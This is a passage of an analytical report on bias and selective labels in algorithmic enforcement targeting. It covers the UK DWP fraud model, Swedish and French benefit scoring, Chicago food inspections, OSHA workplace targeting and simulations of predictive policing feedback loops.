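Of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, DWP tested only age. It could not test sex, race, disability, religion, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy, or marriage and civil partnership, because too few of the people flagged by the model had answered the equality questions on the Universal Credit form. Those questions are optional, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic unless at least 70% of people have answered.

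DWP also compared results by whether claimants were in a couple, whether they reported an illness, and their nationality, but it warns that these are not proxies for marriage, disability or race. It also says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, which is doubtful because the Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality.

Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination and be using this as an excuse. The criticism is partly fair, because a department that cannot check eight of the nine characteristics has not shown that the model treats those groups equally. DWP could ask a random sample of claimants the equality questions again and explain better why the answers matter.

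### Why DWP kept the model, and what critics said

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that running the model remained reasonable and proportionate. It pointed out that an employee always makes the decision, that the delay is short, and that the model beats random selection. It argued that the alternative, demanding evidence from every applicant, would delay everyone's payments.

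The last point has some merit, since the model flags only a few percent of requests. The savings are less impressive. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* puts them at £4.4 million since May 2022. Schofield gave MPs a similar figure and called the model a small part of DWP's controls. Trendall found that the cost of building and running it is unknown, so it isn't clear that it has paid for itself. DWP's assessment also credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in advances fraud, though most of that fall came from the other controls.

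Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The charity, which had been pressing DWP for several years, complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that DWP had reported "no immediate concerns" from an earlier fairness analysis without publishing the results. It also cited an NAO warning that such tools could unfairly target some claimants. It later obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

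Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, called the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and said DWP had gone to court to keep details of its data risks secret. It is reasonable to call the age results biased, since more flags came with fewer correct ones. For nationality, the published numbers can't show whether the model is biased or fraudulent requests really differ between groups.

Couling objects to doing a fairness analysis here at all, and has renamed it an "effectiveness" assessment. He told MPs that fraudsters pose as legitimate claimants, for example by claiming a disability to get more money, so a model that finds them will appear to target disabled people. That can happen, but this model flagged people who reported an illness barely a third as often as it flagged others, so his example does not describe it. Even where fraudsters do imitate a group, the honest claimants in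 that group still face the extra checks. Publishing each group's false positive share would show how many honest claimants are affected.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, investigated the nationality question and closed the case in August 2026. It reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model, that DWP has effective safeguards, and that the citizens the IMA protects are at no increased risk of disadvantage. Part of the IMA's evidence is classified.

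Despite the IMA's finding about the inputs, DWP's model could still pick up nationality from other details of a claim, as Rotterdam's could pick up ethnicity from language. DWP's own figure for non-UK nationals remains 2.27, but it covers all foreign nationals together. The IMA may therefore still be right about European citizens, though outsiders cannot check.

### Targeted Case Reviews

The advances model determines who waits an extra day or so for a loan. DWP is now testing a model in Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are regularly being paid too much or too little (Welfare Benefits Unit, *Targeted Case Review*). About 6,000 staff, nearly half of them from an outside contractor, work on the reviews, and DWP told MPs that they had looked at 900,000 cases in the previous year.

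In November 2026 DWP told MPs that it was running a live test of a model that picks claims for Universal Credit reviews. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), but researchers have warned that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

Here DWP has a much better benchmark than it has for advances. Its official estimates of fraud and error come from detailed checks on a random sample of about 20,000 benefit cases. Couling told MPs that about 24% of claims contain some error, even if only a penny, and that the reviews were finding errors in about 28% of cases, up from around 20%. The 24% and 28% figures aren't quite comparable, because the reviews concentrate on larger errors. If DWP counted the same errors in both, it could tell whether the new model finds errors more often than random selection would, and for which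 groups. It could also fit the model to the random sample, which would avoid the selective labels in past reviews.

A few weeks before the disclosure, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied on 22 October that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

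The answer is literally compatible with both systems. The advances model refers requests for payment to an employee, and a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and may or may not lead to a fraud investigation. But the answer was unhelpful, because Greenwood mentioned neither DWP's own assessment, which describes the model as referring requests to a human, nor the relative referral and rejection rates by age, which DWP had already published.

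### Child Benefit and missing travel records

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, caused much more disruption with a simple data match. In 2025 it suspended Child Benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records appeared to show that they had left the country and not returned. Many had returned without the records showing it, including some families in Northern Ireland who had flown home through Dublin. HMRC had dropped a check against employment records that could have shown that a parent was still working in Britain. It apologised, and the NAO criticised the checks in June 2026. DWP's employees look at a flagged request before they decide it, whereas HMRC stopped the money first and then asked parents to prove that they lived in Britain. HMRC treated a gap in the records as a fact about a person, as officials also do when they count unchecked claimants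 as clean.

### Sweden's parental benefit model

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to score applications for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home with a sick child. It passed the highest-scoring applicants to investigators, who could look through their social media accounts, request information from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

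The agency refused to give journalists details of the model. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet instead obtained data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data covered people investigated in 2017, some selected by the model and others chosen at random by the agency. In November 2024 they reported that the model had wrongly flagged a disproportionate number of women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It was also poor at finding men and wealthier people who had broken the rules.

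The second finding depended on the random cases, because the flagged applicants don't include the people a model missed. The main weakness is that the data were seven years old and describe the model as it was then.

The inspectorate had reached a similar conclusion in 2018, when it found that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected that analysis as flawed. In 2024 it replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would receive it whether or not the model flagged them. This reply does not address the intrusion of the investigation. The agency also argued that disclosing how the model worked would help people evade it.

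Sweden's data protection authority opened an inquiry in 2025 and closed it that November because the benefits agency had stopped using the model. The agency said it had suspended the model to assess it against the European Union's AI Act. It had no plans to bring the model back, since employers now send it data on parents' absences.

### France's family benefits score

The French family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), scores each recipient household monthly to help decide whom to check. In November 2023, after a long dispute over access, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the source code of two versions of the score, used between 2010 and 2018.

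The code contains a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the total into a probability. The weights raised the scores of people who had low incomes, were out of work, received the minimum income benefit, spent much of their income on rent, or lived in poor neighbourhoods. They also raised the scores of people who received the disabled adults' allowance while working.

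The fund appears to have fitted the score to the results of checks on randomly drawn files. The code alone cannot prove this, because it lists the weights but not the cases used to calculate them. If the files were random, neither selective labels nor a feedback loop can explain why the score bears so heavily on the poor.

The score's target is a better explanation. The score predicts overpayments, most of which come from mistakes in declarations rather than fraud, and people on means-tested benefits have to declare their circumstances more often. Suppose everyone makes a mistake in 3% of their declarations. Someone who fills in one a year has a 3% chance of an error that year, while someone who fills in one every quarter has a chance of 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. A model fitted to data from a perfect random sample would give the second person a much higher risk score, although both are equally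 careful.

The disparity therefore resembles the one in American tax audits, which also came largely from what the algorithm was set to predict. In France, too, changing the disparity would mean changing what the fund looks for, or simplifying the declarations. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations, including Amnesty International France, asked the country's highest administrative court to end the scoring altogether.

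## Restaurant and workplace inspections in the United States

A city health department eventually inspects nearly every restaurant, whereas a benefit office never checks most of its claimants. Chicago inspects most of its roughly 15,000 food businesses twice a year, and the lower-risk ones once a year or once every two years. An algorithm in such a city mainly changes the order of the inspections.

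This removes most of the selective labels problem. If the benefits office in the town with two districts eventually checked everyone, it would find all 500 wrong claims in South, though later than it might have. Some information is still missing, because an inspection record shows what one inspector wrote down on one day, not what a colleague would have written or what the same inspector would have found a month earlier. By contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

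### Chicago's model and the 2014 test

About three dozen inspectors cover Chicago's food businesses, nearly 470 for each inspector. Roughly 15% of inspections find a critical violation, an immediate health hazard such as food kept at the wrong temperature. City analysts built a model to help inspectors reach the businesses with these violations first, and the health department began using it in 2015.

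*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes how the model works. It is a logistic regression, like the French benefits score, and was fitted to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. The analysts left out inspections that followed a complaint, because complaints can reflect customers' biases. Ten of the 16 inputs describe the business and its surroundings, including violations at the last visit, the time since that visit, alcohol and tobacco licences, the day's temperature and nearby burglaries. The other six show which group the inspector belonged to. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, named after colours, to hide individual identities.

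The test took place in September and October 2014. Inspectors visited 1,637 businesses in their usual order and found critical violations at 258 of them. Afterwards the analysts scored the same businesses and rearranged the visits on paper, with the highest scores first and the same number of visits each day. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors found 141 of the 258 (55%) in the first half of the period, and would have found 178 (69%) in that half using the new order. On average, they would have found the violations about seven and a half days earlier.

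The city calls this a pilot, but no inspector followed the model's order. The total would also stay at 258, since the same inspectors would visit the same kitchens. The benefit would be about 1,900 fewer days of kitchens operating with an undetected hazard (258 businesses times 7.5 days).

That figure assumes that a violation found on 20 October was already there on 10 September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this for some hazards. Two temperature-related violations were more common in summer, and in 8,783 inspections of the 51 most common restaurant chains, both became more frequent as the monthly average temperature rose. The figure is also an average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and the new order would have delayed the discovery of some violations.

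### How much the score depends on the inspector

The inspector groups have by far the largest weights in the model. The table combines figures from Kannan and colleagues with figures from *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021).

| Inspector group | Inspections in the training data | Hit rate | Hit rate at businesses that another group also inspected | Weight in the model |
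|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 40.2% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 25.2% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 15.1% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | 9.2% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | 6.7% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | 2.5% | −1.306 |

In a logistic regression, a difference of w between two weights multiplies the odds by e^w, so moving a restaurant from the brown group to the purple one multiplies its odds of a critical violation by e^2.861, or about 17. This would raise a predicted risk of 2.5% to 31%, even if nothing in its kitchen had changed. Having had both a critical and a serious violation at the last visit only doubles the odds.

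The table also shows how well the city could do if it ignored everything about the restaurants and ordered visits only by inspector group, with all the purple group's visits first, then the blue group's, and so on. In the training data, the first half of the visits would include about 76% of the visits that found a critical violation. This suggests that the rest of the model adds little, although the figure is not directly comparable with the 69% in the 2014 test, partly because the city formed the groups from much the same records. Using only the inspector's identity, *restaurant inspections*, an independent re-analysis on GitHub, reached almost the same results as the original model.

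Accounts differ on which inspector the input refers to. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the one who made the previous visit. Singh and colleagues take it to be the one making the upcoming visit, which is more likely because the city lists "inspector assigned" among its predictors. If so, the model is partly predicting how strict the next inspector will be.

It also makes the simulated gain hard to achieve. The analysts' new order kept each business with its original inspector, so it moved the purple group's visits earlier and the brown group's later. Singh and colleagues ask whether this would have left the brown inspectors idle in the meantime. If the city instead sent brown inspectors to some of the purple group's restaurants, they would probably record fewer violations than the purple inspectors would.

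### Why strict and lenient inspectors distort the labels

Suppose inspectors never record a violation that isn't there, and let c be the share of real violations that a given inspector writes up. Then

P(recorded violation) = P(real violation) × c

Visiting every restaurant does not make c equal. Suppose two inspectors each cover 500 restaurants, 100 of which have a real critical problem. The strict inspector writes up 90% of these and the lenient one 30%, so the files contain 90 violations in one area and 30 in the other. A model fitted to those files rates the strict inspector's restaurants three times as risky, so inspectors go there first, although the lenient inspector's area still has 70 unrecorded problems, compared with 10 in the strict inspector's.

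Removing the inspector's identity from the inputs only partly helps, because other inputs also reflect the difference in strictness. Far more of the strict inspector's restaurants will have a past violation on file, and any input that identifies the inspector's area will pick up some of the effect too.

The groups' hit rates could in principle differ because the purple group has worse restaurants. Singh and colleagues checked this with the many businesses that inspectors from more than one group had visited. As the table shows, the gap between the groups is just as large there. They also looked at successive visits to the same business, and found that brown inspectors reporting no violation before a purple inspector found one was much more common than the reverse. (Researchers can also use such differences as a statistical tool for estimating what unselected cases would have shown.)

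An inspector with a low citation rate isn't necessarily careless, because inspectors have discretion and some help the owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it. Singh and colleagues conclude that some restaurants with a clean report from a brown inspector probably deserve more scrutiny than many that a purple inspector cited.

### Neighbourhoods that wait longer

The inspectors' habits led to a disparity between neighbourhoods because each group of inspectors works mostly in certain parts of the city. About 98% of the purple group's inspections were in the centre, the North Side and the Far North Side, and none were on the Southwest or Northwest Sides.

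Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and compared the average time to find a critical violation in Chicago's nine regions. Under the inspectors' real schedule, all nine were close to the city average. Under the model's schedule, inspectors would have found violations faster than average in four regions and slower in five, by at least 10 days in two of those five. The slower regions included the Far Southwest, Southwest, West and Northwest Sides. Whole regions moved up or down the schedule, whether or not their restaurants had violations. Differences by race and income were small, but the researchers could estimate them only by treating the people who live near a restaurant as its customers.

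They then tried several repairs:

- **Fitting the model without the inspector groups** reduced the gaps between groups but did not clearly help the regions.
- **Adding fairness constraints** to the model, by three different methods, helped more, but substantial differences between regions remained.
- **Sorting each group's own list** worked best. The original model stayed as it was, but the city would use it only to order the visits within each inspector group, so the number of visits a group makes each day would not change. The gaps between the groups, and between the North and Northwest Sides, almost disappeared.

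The last method gives up some of the speed, but some of that speed was never achievable. It also compares restaurants only with others that similar inspectors judged, which removes much of the label problem. It would not help if an inspector's standards changed over time.

### What happened after 2015

Kannan and colleagues looked for an effect of the model in the city's real inspections from 2010 to 2018. If routine visits were catching problems earlier, inspections that followed complaints should have found no more violations than before. Instead, the hit rates of both routine and complaint inspections rose after January 2015. The researchers suggest that inspectors may have become stricter or the mix of restaurants may have changed. City staff pointed to changes they had made after feedback from the state health department. There is therefore no good evidence that the deployed model found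 violations earlier.

No one has shown a feedback loop in Chicago either. Kannan and colleagues consider one less likely there than in other systems because the city inspects every business anyway, so a high score makes an inspection earlier but doesn't add one. They think a loop is still possible. Inspectors don't see the scores, but they might notice that a restaurant is early in the schedule, guess why and look harder. Inspecting every business would also no longer protect against a loop if the city used the scores to decide how often to visit. A strict inspector's restaurants would then get more visits, which would put more violations on file.

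### Customer reviews as a signal

Customers visit a restaurant far more often than inspectors do. In 2013 Chicago began looking for tweets about food poisoning and helping the people who wrote them file complaints, which led to 150 extra inspections in the first year, according to the City of Chicago (2015). These inspections again produce selective labels, because the department makes them only where someone has complained.

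Boston tried using restaurant reviews to predict the results of its ordinary inspections. With the city's support, Harvard economists and the review site Yelp sponsored an open competition that drew on more than 230,000 reviews (*Harnessing the Power of the Crowd to Increase Capacity for Data Science*, 2016). The organisers tested the entries on inspections that took place after the competitors had submitted their algorithms, so nobody could tailor a model to the results. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, who helped run the competition, found the algorithms cheap and "reasonably accurate" (*Crowdsourcing City Government*, 2016). That finding does not show how much the reviews added to the inspection history a health department already has.

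*Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* (Altenburger and Ho, 2019) examined that question with data from Seattle. An earlier study had reported that a model could use the words in Yelp reviews to tell clean restaurants from dirty ones with 83% accuracy, better than with past inspections. That study's test used only 612 of the roughly 13,000 inspections in its dataset. Half had the worst results and half had no violations, leaving out the 63% in between. The clean half also came from the top of a file sorted by restaurant, so the same restaurants appeared repeatedly and a model could score well by recognising their names.

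When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean inspections at random instead, accuracy fell to 69% for review words, compared with 71% for inspection history. On the full dataset, with clean and dirty restaurants counted equally, accuracy was 62% for review words and 67% for inspection history. They then predicted the penalty score itself. Guessing the average for every restaurant gave a typical error of about 15 points. A model with inspection history, cuisine and postcode reduced the error to about 13.5 points, and adding the Yelp data did not reduce it further. Reviews helped only when the model had little other information, such as the postcode alone.

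#### Whose complaints reach the inspectors

Reviews can also bring customers' prejudices into enforcement. Ho and Altenburger (Food Safety News, 2019) matched more than 77,000 New York inspections with calls to the city about food poisoning, and analysed the Seattle reviews in a similar way. Asian restaurants were more likely to attract complaints than other restaurants with the same inspection score. Food poisoning usually takes days to appear, but people often blame the last meal they ate, so preconceptions about which kitchens are dirty can affect which restaurant they report.

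The comparison uses inspection scores to measure a restaurant's hygiene, and those scores vary with the inspector. But the complaints would be fair only if inspectors were consistently lenient towards Asian restaurants, and the researchers think diners are unlikely to judge a kitchen better than a full-time inspector. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (2019), they also studied a statistical method for removing the bias and warn that such methods may have limited use.

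In the Seattle area, people use Yelp more in neighbourhoods with fewer minority residents, more education and less unemployment. A department that relied on it could inspect Asian restaurants too often and overlook unreviewed restaurants in poorer areas. The difference between what officials discover and what people report matters even more in policing.

#### Newer studies of reviews

*Investigating the Association Between Text-Based Indications of Foodborne Illness from Yelp Reviews* (Shaveet, Su and colleagues, 2025) found almost no correlation between signs of illness in New York reviews and inspection scores in 2023. But it compared averages for whole census tracts, which could hide a single bad restaurant. A study by Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas, summarised in INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026), found that New York reviews contained useful information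 about pests, spoiled food and food temperature, which customers can notice, but little about less visible problems.

*Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) describes a system designed for Santa Clara County, California, that would move a restaurant up the inspection queue as soon as a worrying review appeared. A language model reads the reviews, and the system ignores any that are older than the last inspection, because an inspector has checked the kitchen since then. The researchers tested the system on eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin. Inspection history alone flagged none of them, but with reviews the system flagged seven, on average 117 days before the closure.

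The result is weaker than it sounds. One of the seven flags came from a review about undercooked chicken, which has nothing to do with vermin, and the researchers chose the system's settings using the same eight cases. Most importantly, the system also flagged two of the six comparison restaurants, which never closed. At that rate, inspectors in a county with 3,000 restaurants would have 1,000 flags to follow up. The researchers point out that some flags on restaurants that never closed could be correct, because a restaurant that cleans up before anyone visits looks the same in the data as a false alarm.

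They also used 7,953 inspections to test a score based only on inspection history. Visiting the top-ranked 30% of restaurants caught 49% of the major violations, clearly better than picking 30% at random. Their headline gain of 69 days is less convincing because it compares the average time to find that 49% with the average time to find the roughly 90% that a full schedule caught, so the two averages cover different violations.

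### Random inspections of workplaces

None of the restaurant studies measured whether inspections make anyone safer. This is hard to measure because regulators usually inspect places that have recently had problems. A factory with unusually many injuries one year will tend to have fewer the next, even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate how much the inspection reduced injuries.

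An OSHA programme called Site-Specific Targeting offered a way around this. It selected workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff for inspection (Li and Singleton, 2017, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*). OSHA allocated some of these inspections at random, which made the workplaces it visited comparable with those it did not. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this lottery to estimate the inspections' effect. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. These figures imply that a typical workplace in the study would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time without an inspection.

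The design also avoids the selective labels problem, even though OSHA visits so few workplaces. It measures injuries, which employers record whether or not an inspector comes, rather than violations, which only an inspector can find. But the data depend on employers' honesty. The study would understate the benefit of inspections if they led companies to keep better records, and overstate it if they led companies to hide injuries.

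### Risk and the effect of a visit

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. They used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. Choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual choices did. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

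The two targets can differ a great deal in principle, and the number of violations is different again. Here are three invented workplaces:

| Workplace | Violations an inspector would find | Serious injuries in five years without a visit | Injuries a visit would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 12 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Meat plant | 2 | 40 | 1 |
| Foundry | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The warehouse has many violations, but most concern paperwork. The meat plant follows the rules, and its injuries come from work the rules barely cover. At the foundry, an inspector would order guards on machines that are injuring people. An agency that predicts violations would visit the warehouse, one that predicts injuries would visit the meat plant, and one that predicts the effect of a visit would go to the foundry. OSHA's records include workplaces like the meat plant. A University of Pennsylvania researcher argued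 in a piece published by the Center for Progressive Reform that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many companies that fully comply, and misses dangerous ones that under-report their injuries or have been lucky so far.

To predict the effect, an agency needs to estimate, for workplaces with characteristics x,

effect(x) = average injuries without a visit − average injuries with a visit

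Both averages have to come from comparable workplaces, which the lottery provides. A model of risk needs only the first average. If every visit prevented exactly 9% of a workplace's injuries, the effect would be proportional to the risk, and both models would rank workplaces identically. Targeting by risk did nearly as well, which suggests that the effect of a visit tends to rise with the number of injuries among the workplaces OSHA studied. An agency without a lottery could therefore get most of the gain from injury reports alone.

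Predicting violations, as Chicago's model does, may not work as well. Studies disagree about whether restaurant inspection results predict outbreaks of food poisoning. Singh and colleagues cite one from the Seattle area that found a link and one from Miami-Dade County that found none. Kannan and colleagues add that a hit rate can rise because inspectors are choosing better or because restaurants are getting worse.

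In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, Johnson, Levine and Toffel urged OSHA to use machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. The evidence for this approach comes from workplaces with high reported injury rates, because only they were in the lottery. Applying the model to the millions of others would mean assuming that inspections work in much the same way there. Using reported injuries as the target would also give employers another reason not to report them.

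## Simulated police patrols in Oakland and Baltimore

Police forces have a partial equivalent of the injury records that OSHA's researchers used. Victims and witnesses tell the police about many crimes regardless of where officers patrol, and these become reported incidents. Discovered incidents are crimes that officers come across themselves, so they are recorded only where officers went. A forecast built on discovered incidents can send patrols back to the places where earlier patrols found crime.

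Most of the evidence for these feedback loops comes from simulations. According to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, few independent researchers have tested the forecasts that police forces buy, because the companies that make the software have not published their raw data.

### The aftershock model

Place-based forecasting predicts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. The American company PredPol sold one of the best-known systems and published its method in academic journals. The software divides a city into small squares and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The model comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a crime can do the same, as when a burglar returns to the same street or one gang retaliates against another.

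The predicted crime rate in a square is

rate today = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the square's background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. The fitting procedure estimates how likely it is that each past crime was set off by an earlier one, uses those estimates to calculate μ, θ and ω, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

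Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.027 to today's rate, one from a week ago adds 0.015, and one from 30 days ago adds 0.0015. An ordinary hot-spot map of the past month would count all three equally. Such maps are the most common forecasting tools, according to *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017). They often use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on the map at the site of each crime and adds up the humps.

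It is not clear how much the aftershocks help. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes a test in which the full model beat both a model with only fixed hot spots and one with only aftershocks. But *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites an experiment in Pittsburgh in which a simple moving average captured more crime than the aftershock model.

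### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because drug use can be estimated without police data. They combined an artificial population, built to match the city's real one, with a national health survey that covers drug use, and estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

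Drug arrests in the police records were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. But the estimated drug users were spread much more evenly, roughly in line with population.

The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. This disparity came from the police records rather than from a feedback loop, because the algorithm's choices never changed the data in this experiment.

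In another experiment, Lum and Isaac simulated the feedback loop by increasing the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent extra patrols and feeding the result into the next day's forecast. Compared with a run that had no added crimes, the predicted rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, and it limits how far the records can drift apart, since a square with 10 real records can never have more than about 12.

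PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. The company has also said that it does not use arrests or traffic stops. Lum answered critics in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group:

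- **Arrests.** The Oakland data also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest.
- **Where people use drugs.** About 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and most drug use happens indoors, so a user's home is a reasonable stand-in for the place of the crime.
- **Other crimes.** Reports from the public are also uneven, because some communities call the police more readily than others.

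The last reply matters most to PredPol's real customers, but the Oakland experiment did not test it. The experiment shows what the algorithm does with very skewed records, and MacDonald in effect agreed that the records are skewed when he gave his reason for leaving out drug crime.

### An urn with two neighbourhoods

Ensign and colleagues replaced the software with a model simple enough for a proof. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day:

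1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area it stands for.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A, or λ_B in B.
3. If there is a crime, the officer adds a ball of that area's colour.

Suppose the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones. On a day when it gains a ball, the chance that the new ball is red is

n_A × λ_A ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

If the two crime rates are equal, they cancel, and the chance is n_A ÷ (n_A + n_B), which is A's share of the existing records. On average, that share therefore stays the same, like the 400–100 split in the town with two districts. In any single run, it shifts randomly early on, then settles as the urn fills and each new ball changes it less.

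The officer never learns that the areas are equally dangerous. Instead, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, one of a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, with a shape set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so 90–10 is as probable as 50–50. If it starts with 609 and 379, A's share will almost certainly end up between about 58% and 65%.

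### When the crime rates differ

If the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually receives almost all the patrols. Each day, on average, A's count grows by the fraction λ_A ÷ (n_A + n_B) and B's by the fraction λ_B ÷ (n_A + n_B). With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A's count grows by about 1% whenever B's grows by 1.1%, so over time A's count becomes proportional to B's count raised to the power 10/11. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) proves a general theorem that gives the same power and shows that chance affects only the constant in front.

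Both counts keep growing, but A's share shrinks towards zero. Ensign and colleagues do not say how long this takes. The power law makes it possible to work that out, here for an urn that starts with 100 records from each area and follows the average path:

| B's share of patrols | Records in A | Records in B | Patrols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 744 | 909 | 14,000 |
| 60% | 5,800 | 8,700 | 134,000 |
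| 75% | 5.9 million | 17.7 million | 220 million |
| 90% | 350 billion | 3.1 trillion | 32 trillion |

At one patrol a day, B's share would take nearly 40 years to reach 55% and about 370 years to reach 60%. When rates are this close, the starting records and early luck matter far more to a real force than B's eventual takeover.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They compared the area with the most drug records (Top1) with the area that had the second most (Top2), and then with an area picked at random.

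| Area | Incidents on record at the start | Estimated drug incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
| Top1 | 609 | 3.69 |
| Top2 | 379 | 2.82 |
| Random | 7 | 2.36 |

The goal was for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Top1 should therefore receive 56.7% of patrols when paired with Top2 (3.69 out of 6.51) and 61.0% when paired with Random. In both cases, the simulated urn converged on sending 100% of patrols to Top1.

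The pairing with Random is a weak test, because Top1 started with 609 balls against 7, which already gave it 98.9% of the patrols on the first day. The pairing with Top2 shows a real takeover, which was fast because each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing every day, to imitate the limited period of data that PredPol uses. These removals kept the urn at roughly 350 balls, so new records always had a large effect, and the ratio of Top1's balls to Top2's doubled about every nine months on average.

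Ensign and colleagues report similar results when no balls vanish, but the takeover should then be much slower. The power law implies that Top2 would still be getting about 30% of patrols after 1,000 days. A force that trains its model only on recent records may get a more current forecast, but it also speeds up the loop.

### What reported incidents change

So far the urn has held only discovered incidents. Now suppose that residents of both areas also report crimes every day, wherever the officer is. Let x be A's long-run share of patrols, and let w_d and w_r be the weights that the system gives to discovered and reported incidents. If both kinds follow the true crime rates, the share settles where A's part of the new records equals x:

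x = (w_d × λ_A × x + w_r × λ_A) ÷ (w_d × [λ_A × x + λ_B × (1 − x)] + w_r × [λ_A + λ_B])

With equal weights, solving this for the Oakland areas gives:

| Top1's share of patrols | Paired with Top2 | Paired with Random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Discovered incidents only | 100% | 100% |
| Discovered and reported incidents | 59.9% | 65.9% |

Reported incidents reduce the error to between three and five percentage points but, as Ensign and colleagues emphasise, do not remove it completely. The starting records no longer affect the result, even when one area starts with 609 and the other with 7.

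For many crimes the effect would be even smaller. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses account for about 80% of the crimes reported to police, and officers on the scene for about 6%. If discovered incidents made up 6% of the urn's new records, Top1's share against Top2 would be 57.1%, less than half a percentage point too high. But drug possession usually has no victim to call the police, so officers discover most recorded cases. PredPol's decision to leave out drug crime therefore removes much of this feedback loop, as long as the public's reports are accurate.

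Ensign and colleagues ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself, training it on the previous 180 days of records. The shares of patrols it assigned to each area varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct values, even with many reported incidents in the data.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

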